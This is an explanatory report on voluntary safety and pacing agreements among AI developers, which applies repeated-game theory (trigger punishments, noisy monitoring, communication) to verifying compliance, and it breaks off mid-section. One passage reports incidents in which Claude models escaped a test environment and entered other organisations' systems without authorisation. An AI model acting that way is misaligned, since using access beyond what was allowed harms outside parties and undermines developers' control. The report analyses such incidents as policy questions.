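# Signalling and verification of compliance in voluntary agreements among AI developers

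## The agreements AI developers have made and proposed

A voluntary agreement among AI developers is a commitment that several companies make to each other, to a government or to the public without a law requiring it. These companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety reports and let outsiders examine their controls. In 2026 some of their leaders went further and argued that the whole industry should slow down together. A joint slowdown is hard to sustain because a company that slows down loses ground to rivals that quietly carry on. Each company therefore needs a way to tell whether the others comply (verification) and a way to show that it complies itself, or to explain credibly why on some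 occasion it did not (signalling).

AI developers have made pledges brokered by governments and published their own safety policies. Pacing agreements, under which developers would slow or pause the development of more capable models, are under discussion, but nobody has yet concluded one.

### Pledges brokered by governments

On 21 July 2023 the White House gathered seven companies to announce a common set of commitments. COSSA's *White House Secures Commitments from Leading AI Companies for Safer AI Development* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

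The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises. The companies promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. They would also reward outsiders who report flaws, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model. The last two promises, to research societal risks and to use AI against problems such as climate change, are too general for anyone to identify a breach. The companies intended to keep all eight promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

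A scope clause narrows these commitments considerably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* reported that the July pledges covered only future models superior to those then available. In the September text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful" than the strongest model the company has already produced. So a lagging company has committed to report on its new best model, but a leading company can release an equally strong model without a report if it has already produced a stronger one.

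The second government-brokered pledge came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and included companies from outside the United States. Its 16 signatories included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. They promised to publish outlines of how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, in the words of the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan. This promise is much stronger than anything in the 2023 list because it covers development as well as release, but each company judges for itself whether its mitigations are sufficient.

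On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general) with six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The heads of other large technology firms came to the meeting but did not sign. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they included Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, although both companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges.

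The Accord runs to about a page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its wording. It sets out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
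2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes whatever problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports of the internal teams and the auditors and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

Most of this was not new. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies already took some of these measures in some form or had promised them before. The new part may be that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggested that this could prove the most important part of the document, if it lets competitors discuss safety without breaking competition law.

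It is unclear how firmly the signatories committed themselves. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, pointed out that the Accord says companies "should" adopt the four layers, which is a recommendation. But the signatories also declare in the text that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. The Accord states no consequences for a company that does not comply, as Rozen and Alper (2026) reported in *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*; Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe one method of testing. Each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor reports to that company's board. The four layers do not give signatories access to each other's results.

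The deadlines came later, in a White House statement issued after members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026. According to CNA's (2026) summary of the statement, each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The technical controls themselves have no common deadline, so a company can meet the December deadlines without putting any in place. The statement, quoted at more length in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), requires only "a roadmap and timeline" for these controls by 31 December.

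### Policies that each company publishes for itself

Several developers also publish standing safety policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Such a policy usually names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, describes how the company will test for it, and sets out the safeguards the company will have in place before it trains or releases a model with that ability. The Seoul pledge made this practice a joint commitment of 16 companies.

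Such a policy is a promise to the public, and the company that makes it also interprets it and can rewrite it. A rival can read in the policy what the company intends to do under stated conditions, but has to rely on the company to say whether those conditions have arisen.

### Proposals to pace development

A company that keeps the pledges and policies described so far is not much worse off if its rivals ignore theirs. A firm that publishes a safety report, for example, loses fairly little if a competitor publishes none. Pacing is different, because how much a company loses by slowing down depends entirely on what its rivals do.

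In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow its own development if its rivals verifiably did the same. In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had gathered 1,171 signatures by the end of the month, including those of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that once AI systems do the work of improving AI systems, progress could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the result. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but it does not call for a slowdown now.

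Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September 2026, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out its three steps. In the first, frontier companies give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately and unconditionally, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company would do the same. In the second, frontier companies coordinate, with help from the US and other democratic governments, on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third step extends coordination to authoritarian states. According to Amodei, the easiest form of this would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be hardest.

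Only the second and third steps include a pacing agreement. A company can take the first step alone, but it matters for pacing because evaluators inside a company might one day supply the evidence needed for a joint limit.

### Two games

Two simple models from game theory help distinguish the reasons such an agreement might fail. In both, developers A and B each choose to slow down or to race. Each cell below gives the outcome's value to A, then to B, in invented units. The first model is the prisoner's dilemma.

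| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both slowed. Information alone is not enough to prevent this, because A still gains by racing even if it knows that B has slowed. Something has to make cheating less attractive than slowing, such as the prospect that B will discover it and race in every later round.

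The assurance game differs only in the reward for racing while the other side slows, which falls from 5 to 3, perhaps because the company believes that an uncontrolled race endangers the winner too.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to slow if B slows and to race if B races. Joint slowing and joint racing are both stable, and A's choice depends on the probability *p* that it thinks B will comply. On average, slowing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown will still race if it thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to comply, and in this case good evidence about the rival can be enough to change its mind.

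The threshold also depends on how much the cheated party loses. Writing about a speed limit between states, Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". If he is right, slowing while the other party does not might be worth 1 instead of 0. The same calculation then lowers the threshold to one-half, so a mild limit requires less trust than a full pause.

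It is unclear whether the developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, and their public statements do little to settle it. A company in either game would call for a joint slowdown. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, it prefers a joint slowdown (4) to a joint race (2), and once the agreement was in force it could try for 5 by breaking it. The employees' statement is somewhat more useful on a narrower point, which is what developers expect of each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge is useful in an assurance game because each company will slow only if it expects the other to do so. But the employees who added comments did so in a personal capacity, and their employers' incentives may differ from their own.

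### What outsiders can see

In both games, a player can eventually find out what the other did. This assumption holds better for some of the promises AI developers have made or proposed than for others.

| Promised act | Where it appears | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each significant new model | 2023 commitments | The report and its date, but not what it leaves out |
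| Mark AI-generated images and sound | 2023 commitments | The marks themselves, given a tool to detect them |
| Publish an outline of how to measure risks | Seoul 2024 | The outline |
| Hire an external auditor | Accord 2026 | The appointment, if the company announces it; the findings go to the board |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 2023 commitments | Nothing, unless a theft becomes public |
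| Monitor models during training | Accord 2026 | Nothing directly |
| Refrain from developing a model that is too risky | Seoul 2024 | Nothing before a release |
| Slow the training of stronger models, or their use in AI research | Pacing proposals | Nothing directly; later releases offer a delayed hint |

Anyone can see a developer's releases and published documents as soon as they appear. Training runs and internal use take place on computers the company owns or rents, and competitors learn of them from leaks, inference or the company's own disclosures. This is a particular problem for pacing. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were concerned with models that speed up AI research, and a developer can use such a model for months without releasing it. It could even stop launching products altogether and appear to be holding back while moving faster than before.

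### Kinds of departure

If one party learns that another's conduct does not match the agreement, the appropriate response depends on the cause.

A company may breach the Accord by accident. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These disclosures came before the Accord, but a similar incident now would be a failure of its first layer, even if no one at the company intended it.

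Companies can also depart from an agreement in good faith because its wording is ambiguous. The 2023 commitments require a report for "significant" releases of models "overall more powerful" than the company's previous best. A new model might write better code than its predecessor but handle scientific questions worse. Its developer and a rival could reasonably disagree about whether it requires a report. The developer's good faith is more doubtful if it knows how the others read the clause and picks the convenient reading anyway.

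Inability means failing after an honest attempt. For example, a signatory of the Accord might look for an external auditor before 31 December and find that no qualified one is free. Ignorance is harder to deal with. A research group might start a training run above an agreed limit without telling management, which goes on assuring the other companies that its company is complying. The assurance is sincere but false, so a rival who correctly judges the executives to be honest still wrongly believes that the company is complying.

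These four departures are innocent, because none results from a decision to gain at the others' expense. A permitted exception differs from them because the agreement itself allows it. Under the 2023 text, a company publishes its tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A report with no section on biological weapons may therefore comply fully. This escape clause is unusually generous, since a company gives up nothing by using it and no outsider checks whether disclosure would be irresponsible.

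Cheating is a deliberate departure from an agreement to gain an advantage, and it is usually concealed. A developer that announced a pause and then continued the same training run under another project name would be cheating. If a rival noticed the activity, the developer would have a strong reason to describe it as one of the other five kinds of departure. A missing safety report looks the same from outside whether the company forgot to post it, read the scope clause narrowly, had not finished the tests, believed a subsidiary had published it, judged it too dangerous to publish, or wanted to hide its contents.

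## Theory: how to respond to a breach that may be innocent

A rival that cannot tell why a safety report is missing still has to decide how to respond. If it overlooks every departure, others can cheat without consequence, but if it abandons the agreement at the first one, a single accident can end the agreement. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s as repeated games with imperfect public monitoring. In these games, the same parties face the same choice each round, and after each round they all see the same evidence of what the others did, which can be misleading. Much of the theory grew out of the study of cartels, whose members agree to sell less than they could and can profit by secretly selling more.

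### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price can mean that a member has secretly oversold, or only that demand was weak. The members therefore agree on a trigger price. Each sells its restricted share until the market price falls below the trigger. They then all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before resuming their restricted shares.

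A member that oversells earns more immediately but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. In a working cartel of this kind, the extra risk of a price war cancels out the extra profit, so no member oversells. Each firm can work this out for its competitors too, so it knows that they have also kept their promise. When the price falls below the trigger, the members start a price war even though they all know that weak demand caused the fall.

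Green and Porter argue that the firms do not disregard the low price, despite the cartel's perfect record, because that record depends on their responding to low prices. If the firms routinely excused low prices, overselling would carry no risk and every firm would do it. A single firm also cannot gain by sitting out the price war, because restricting its own output while the others compete only loses it sales.

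These episodes can take up a lot of time. In an example of Green and Porter's, firms observe prices weekly, an honest week has a 2.5 per cent chance of a price below the trigger, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The industry then has about one price war a year and is in a price war a fifth of the time, although no firm has cheated. Green and Porter showed that even a stable cartel can produce price wars, which observers had usually taken as a sign that a cartel was falling apart. If AI developers occasionally suspended a pacing agreement, outsiders could also wrongly conclude that it was falling apart.

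Green and Porter also note that such a cartel does best by restricting output somewhat less than a monopolist would. A smaller restriction leaves firms less to gain by overselling, so the price wars can be shorter or rarer. By the same logic, a mild limit on the pace of AI development would need less punishment to sustain it than a full pause.

### An example with two laboratories

Suppose two AI laboratories agree to slow down, and each decides every quarter whether to keep to it. The payoffs are the usual ones in research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and are not empirical estimates.

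| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

After each quarter, a monitor visible to both laboratories either raises an alarm or does not. The chance of an alarm is *p*₀ = 0.10 if both complied (the false alarm rate) and *p*₁ = 0.60 if one cheated (the detection rate). Each laboratory values the next quarter at *d* = 0.9 times the current one (the discount factor). After an alarm, both laboratories stop complying for *T* quarters and then start again. The task is to find the shortest *T* that makes cheating unprofitable.

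Racing for ever would be worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, or 1/(1 − *d*), to each laboratory. Let *S* be what the agreement adds to that, counted from a quarter in which both comply. A suspension of *T* quarters uses up the first part of this surplus and costs each laboratory (1 − *d*ᵀ)*S*. In a quarter of joint compliance a laboratory earns 2 more than it would by racing, and it then moves on to the next quarter with the same surplus, minus the cost of a suspension if a false alarm has occurred:

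*S* = 2 + *dS* − *p*₀*d*(1 − *d*ᵀ)*S*

Solving for *S* gives

*S* = 2 / [1 − *d* + *p*₀*d*(1 − *d*ᵀ)]

A laboratory that cheats for one quarter earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. It also raises the chance of a suspension from *p*₀ to *p*₁, which costs it (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*d*(1 − *d*ᵀ)*S* on average. Cheating does not pay if this cost is at least 2. Putting in the expression for *S* and rearranging gives the condition

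1 − *d* ≤ (*p*₁ − 2*p*₀) · *d* · (1 − *d*ᵀ)

The false alarm rate counts twice here. An honest laboratory faces a chance *p*₀ of an alarm in any case, so cheating adds only *p*₁ − *p*₀. False alarms also make the whole agreement less valuable, so a suspension takes less away from the cheat. (The factor is exactly 2 because the gain from one quarter's cheating happens to equal the gain from one quarter of joint compliance.)

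With the numbers above, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.36 × (1 − 0.9ᵀ). For *T* = 3 the right side is 0.098, just too small. For *T* = 4 it is 0.124, so a suspension of four quarters is enough. Each laboratory then earns an average of 2.53 per quarter, weighting later quarters by the discount factor, instead of the 3 it would earn if the monitor never erred. In the long run, even though neither laboratory ever cheats, they comply for an average of ten quarters at a time and then race for four.

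The same formulas show how much depends on the quality of the evidence.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Shortest sufficient suspension | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 3 quarters | 2.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 4 quarters | 2.53 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 8 quarters | 1.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | None is long enough | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 quarters | 2.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | None is long enough | 1.00 |
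| 0.01 | 0.20 | 10 quarters | 2.89 |

Halving the false alarm rate to 0.05 helps more than raising the detection rate to 0.90. Once the false alarm rate passes about 0.24, even the threat of permanently ending the agreement does not deter cheating, and the laboratories return to an open race.

### What an alarm says about guilt

In the example nobody cheats, so every alarm is false, but real partners vary. Suppose 5 per cent cheat whatever the incentives. Out of 1,000 partners, 50 cheat and set off 30 alarms, while 950 comply and set off 95. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that a partner who sets off an alarm has cheated is 30 in 125, or 24 per cent.

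This evidence would fall far short of a conviction in court. But a laboratory that suspended the agreement only when cheating was more likely than not would never act on a single alarm. Its partners would notice, and far more than 5 per cent of them would soon be cheating. Bayes' rule is the right tool for judging what a partner did, but the response to an alarm also has to take account of what partners will do later if alarms have no consequences.

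An agreement can therefore provide for a suspension without accusing anyone. Its text might say that an alarm of a certain kind leads to four quarters off, much as a motor insurer may raise the premium after a claim without deciding whether the driver was careless. The weak point of such a clause is the moment after a false alarm. Both laboratories then know that they would be better off skipping the suspension, which costs each of them about 5.2 units in the example. If they expect to talk each other out of it, the alarm is no deterrent. (Whether a good explanation should shorten the suspension is the subject of the next section.)

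### Acting only on strong evidence

The bottom row of the table has the highest payoff, although the monitor catches a cheat only one time in five. This row could describe the same monitor with a stricter threshold, so that the laboratories act only on the most damning alarms. They suspend the agreement for ten quarters instead of four, but do so by mistake only once in a hundred quarters of compliance.

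*Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that, in the kind of cartel Green and Porter studied, a severe response to a narrow range of bad evidence generally works better than a mild response to a wide range, because the wide range includes many results that honest firms produce. Under the best rules, the members either carry on after each period as if nothing had happened or switch to the harshest punishment that they would actually carry out.

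The same three economists then developed a general method in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990). Its central idea is "self-generation". Under an agreement, each party can expect a worse future after bad evidence than after good evidence. The parties must want to go through with either future when the time comes, so a threat that nobody would carry out does not count. In the example, a laboratory's future is worth 25.3 in a normal quarter and 20.0 at the start of a suspension, and both figures come from behaviour that neither laboratory would want to change on its own.

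Pearce and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the most efficient agreements use only extreme futures. For the two laboratories, the best such rule is a lottery after each alarm, with a 28 per cent probability that the agreement ends for good. Otherwise it continues at once. This raises the average payoff from 2.53 to 2.60, because the probability can be set at exactly the level that deters cheating, whereas a fixed punishment has to last a whole number of quarters. Companies seem unlikely to sign such a clause, but 2.60 is a useful ceiling. When both laboratories react to each quarter's alarm and bear the punishment together, their average cannot exceed 3 − 2*p*₀/(*p*₁ − *p*₀). This formula does not include the discount factor, so greater patience cannot raise the average above 2.60. To do that, the laboratories need better evidence or a better way of using the evidence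 they have.

### Reviewing evidence in batches

One option is to let evidence build up before judging it. Suppose an assessor makes ten checks over a review period, each with the error rates of the example, and reports a breach only if at least four raise an alarm. An honest laboratory would fail such a review 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.5 per cent for a laboratory that cheats throughout. If 5 per cent of partners cheat throughout, the chance that a partner cheated is 80 per cent after a failed review, compared with 24 per cent after a single alarm.

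Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, showed that waiting can also improve incentives. They compared the effects on cooperation of a lower interest rate (meaning more patient parties), shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter lag before the parties receive the accumulated evidence. If monitoring is perfect, all three help equally. If it is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps, but the other two changes make cooperation harder when the parties are already patient, so faster reporting can damage an agreement.

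One rare punishment can deter cheating in several periods at once. Suppose the two laboratories are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98. If they react to every alarm, their average payoff still cannot exceed 2.60. Now suppose the monitor reports only after every second quarter, and the laboratories suspend the agreement only if both quarters produced an alarm. Honest laboratories trigger a suspension with probability 0.01, and a laboratory that cheats in one of the two quarters triggers it with probability 0.06. Cheating still makes a suspension six times as likely, but honest laboratories now risk a mistaken suspension once every two quarters instead of every quarter. Their average payoff rises to 2.80. Because a suspension is so unlikely, it has to last 31 quarters to deter cheating. At the original discount factor of 0.9, even ending the agreement permanently would not be enough.

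Batches also work only if nobody sees the evidence early. A laboratory that learns the first quarter produced no alarm knows the joint condition can no longer be met, so it can cheat in the second quarter without risk. An assessor who reviews a company every six months would have to withhold interim findings from that company as well as its rivals.

A single brief breach is also easy to hide in a batch. With ten checks and a threshold of four, cheating during one of them raises the chance of failing the review only from 1.3 to 3.5 per cent. This matters more for a breach that takes a day, such as copying a rival's model weights, than for a forbidden training run that lasts months. A longer review also gives a cheat more time to benefit before anyone responds.

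The kind of event the monitor records also matters. Pearce and colleagues (1991) found that frequent reactions do less harm when evidence arrives as occasional bad news, such as an alarm that cheating makes more likely, than when it arrives as occasional good news. Suppose an honest company receives a clean certificate twice a year on average and a cheat receives one once a year. On any given day both will almost certainly receive nothing, so rivals learn almost nothing from a day without a certificate and have to wait much longer before its absence is useful evidence. An alarm that rings six times as often for cheats is equally informative on whatever day it rings.

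### Making only the suspect pay

In Green and Porter's cartel, everyone suffers in a price war because the firms cannot tell from a low market price who oversold. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, examined what is possible when the evidence can show who was responsible. Their central condition is that a breach by one party must produce a different pattern of evidence from a breach by another. If this condition and some technical requirements are met, and the parties are patient enough, they can come as close as they like to full cooperation, however noisy the evidence is.

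A variant of the example shows why. Each laboratory now has its own alarm, with the same error rates as before, and pays the other a fine in the next quarter if its alarm rings. Cheating gains a laboratory 2 and raises its chance of a fine by 0.5, so a fine of 4.5 is enough to deter it. When both laboratories comply, false alarms only transfer money between them, and each receives fines as often as it pays them, so each still earns the full 3 on average. If fines are not possible, the laboratory whose alarm rang could instead keep to the limit for a quarter while the other is free to race. Under the payoffs above, the two together earn 5 in that quarter, compared with 6 if both comply and 2 if both race.

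This is a strong argument for monitoring each company separately instead of measuring the whole industry's progress. But the theorem shows only what patient parties could achieve. It covers every outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure on its own, including many poor ones, and it gives no reason to expect companies to settle on a good one.

### Tit-for-tat, generosity and contrition

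Tit-for-tat is the best-known way to respond to one particular partner. A player complies in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy became famous after winning computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. It copes badly with mistakes. The table below follows two players, A and B, after B departs once by accident in round 2. C stands for complying and D for departing, with A's move first.

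| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (B slips) | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 3 | D, C | D, C | D, D |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | D, C | C, C | C, C |

Under tit-for-tat, A punishes the slip in round 3, B punishes the punishment in round 4, and they take turns until another mistake interrupts them. Each now earns 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5. Further mistakes can restore cooperation or lead to joint racing, and over a long enough time the players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible combinations. Their average is then 2.25, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes only postpone this result. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

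Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity, which means forgiving a fixed share of departures at random. If each player forgives one departure in three, a slip leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. With the payoffs used here, one in three is also about the largest share a player can safely forgive. A player who departs on purpose gains 2 at once and loses 3 in the next round if the other retaliates, so if future rounds count as much as the present one, deterrence requires retaliation at least two times in three. As the philosopher Grim recounts, Nowak and Sigmund reached a similar conclusion in 1992 with a simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population. When random errors occurred, generous tit-for-tat eventually displaced the strict version.

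After an accidental departure, a contrite player accepts one round of retaliation without hitting back, as B does in the middle column of the table. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested both generosity and contrition. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to noise. Against players who had, contrition did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without leaving an opening for exploitation. They also tested Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a high payoff and changes it after a low one. Pavlov recovers from an accidental departure within two rounds, but they found that it was not robust. For example, against an opponent who always departs, it complies every other round and earns nothing in those rounds.

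Contrition works only if the offender knows what it did. If A mistakes B's compliance for a breach and retaliates, B sees an unprovoked attack and hits back, and the feud begins again. The same happens if a research group breaks a limit without telling its management, which then mistakes the other companies' response for aggression. Shared evidence helps because a company that sees the same alarm as its rivals at least understands why they are retaliating.

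Later work suggests that these results may not generalise. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs. A 2025 preprint reports on a much larger tournament, in which the best entry from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th, behind mostly machine-trained strategies, but it still recommends generosity in noisy settings. By contrast, in the simulations in Ioannou (2011), *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, the strategies that prevailed tolerated fewer defections as errors became more common.

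The two-laboratory example suggests why both findings could be right. Generosity is much safer when a departure is plain to see and only its motive is in doubt than when the departure itself is uncertain. Suppose a laboratory's partner plays strict tit-for-tat, and the evidence has the example's false alarm rate of 0.10 and detection rate of 0.60. Ignoring discounting, the laboratory earns 2.7 per quarter if it always complies and 2.9 if it cheats every other quarter. One round of retaliation is already too weak to deter cheating, and any forgiveness would weaken it further. A company might therefore be lenient about an accident that a rival has openly disclosed but still insist on a fixed suspension when the monitor detects signs of a hidden training run.

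### What the models take for granted

All these calculations assume that the error rates are known. The figures of 0.10 and 0.60 are invented, and a moderate mistake about them can make the agreement fail. If the true false alarm rate were 0.25, neither the four-quarter suspension nor a longer one would deter anyone. The models also hold the rates fixed, whereas a real cheat would study the monitor and look for ways around it.

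Green and Porter also assume that the industry is stable over time and that firms can vary only their output. Information must be public, apart from what each firm knows about its own production, because firms need a common signal to know when a price war starts and ends. AI developers fit these assumptions poorly. A company that keeps to a limit on training runs can spend the money on chips for later, or on research that gets more out of each chip. The companies' separate auditors under the White House Accord supply no common signal. The reward for cheating may well grow as models improve. If cheating earned 6 instead of 5 in the example, the suspension would need to last at least seven quarters instead of four.

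The parties must also expect many future rounds, since the only penalty is the loss of later cooperation. A discount factor of 0.9 can represent impatience, or a 10 per cent chance each quarter that cooperation will no longer matter by the next. With the example's error rates, no suspension works if the discount factor is below about 0.71. A laboratory that saw a 30 per cent chance of someone permanently winning the race before the next quarter would be below that threshold.

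## Theory: when an explanation or a signal deserves belief

The two laboratories in the running example see the same alarm and respond without asking what caused it. Real developers would often have different evidence about each other, and a company under suspicion would want to explain itself. Communication can help with both problems, but it also gives cheats a chance to explain away evidence against them.

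### When the parties see different things

Suppose two laboratories have no common monitor and each relies on its own evidence about the other, such as chip purchases or conversations with former employees. Neither can see the other's alarms, and each has the usual false alarm rate of 0.10. If both comply and the errors are independent, exactly one laboratory receives an alarm in 18 per cent of quarters, and both do in only 1 per cent. A laboratory that suspends the agreement after a false alarm will therefore usually look to the other like the one that broke it.

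A also has little reason to respond to a private alarm. After a public alarm, A races because it expects B to race, but after a private one it expects B to carry on as before. If the agreement deters cheating, A can also infer that the alarm was false. A would rather ignore the alarm than start a feud. But if B foresees this, it can cheat without provoking a response.

Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, studied this problem in a market where firms can secretly cut prices. Each firm sees only its own sales, which may fall because of a rival's price cut or by chance, so firms with low sales suspect cheating while others do not. They showed that sufficiently patient firms can again cooperate almost fully if they voluntarily tell each other what they have observed, because the reports give them a common record to act on.

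The difficulty is getting honest reports. If A's report leads to a four-quarter suspension, A loses about 5.2 units as well as B, so it would prefer to say nothing. If B pays A a fine instead, A profits from inventing an alarm. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, found that the reluctance to trigger a shared punishment makes sanctions hard to enforce, but that the problem eases with at least three players, because detecting a breach may then not require a report from everyone. A third laboratory also offers a simple remedy for false reports. If B's fine goes to C, A neither gains nor loses by reporting B. (A and C could still agree to accuse B and share the proceeds.)

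Compte also found that players can deter breaches more efficiently by delaying their reports. Delayed reports resemble the batch reviews described earlier, which fail if a laboratory learns halfway through that it has passed. Such early learning is easier to prevent when evidence is private, because B cannot see what A has recorded about it.

A report can be useful even if nobody can check it. *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), by the economists Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna, models a cartel whose members' sales move together as long as everyone charges the agreed price. The members tell each other their sales and start a price war if the figures do not fit this pattern. A secret price cut disturbs the pattern, which makes it harder for the cheating firm to predict the others' sales and report a figure that fits.

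A similar arrangement could work for the two laboratories. Suppose each records every quarter whether its wait for rented chips was long or short, which are equally likely, and both announce their answers simultaneously. The answers match 90 per cent of the time if both comply, but only half the time if one is secretly renting chips for a forbidden run. Treating a mismatch as an alarm gives a false alarm rate of 0.10 and a detection rate of 0.50, and a five-quarter suspension then deters cheating. An honest laboratory has no reason to lie, because its own wait is the best guide to what the other will announce. The arrangement fails if both laboratories get into the habit of always announcing "short".

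Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, also examined what parties can achieve without talking, and proved that the possible outcomes are close to those of a game played only once. How close depends on the parties' patience and the quality of their monitoring. In a prisoner's dilemma with poor monitoring, the outcome is close to both parties racing. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) describes a version of that game in which cooperation requires cheap talk, and a disagreement between the players' reports is the sign of a defection.

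### What a review of alarms can add

Exchanged reports establish what the parties observed, but not why it happened. This version of the example therefore returns to the public alarm and adds a reviewer, who hears the suspected laboratory's explanation before anyone responds. The agreement continues if the reviewer accepts the explanation; otherwise, the reviewer upholds the alarm and both laboratories suspend the agreement. The table applies the running example's formulas to upheld alarms.

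| False alarms cleared | Cheats' alarms cleared | Upheld if all comply | Upheld if one cheats | Shortest sufficient suspension | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 0.10 | 0.60 | 4 quarters | 2.53 |
| 4 in 5 | None | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3 quarters | 2.91 |
| 4 in 5 | 1 in 2 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 6 quarters | 2.84 |
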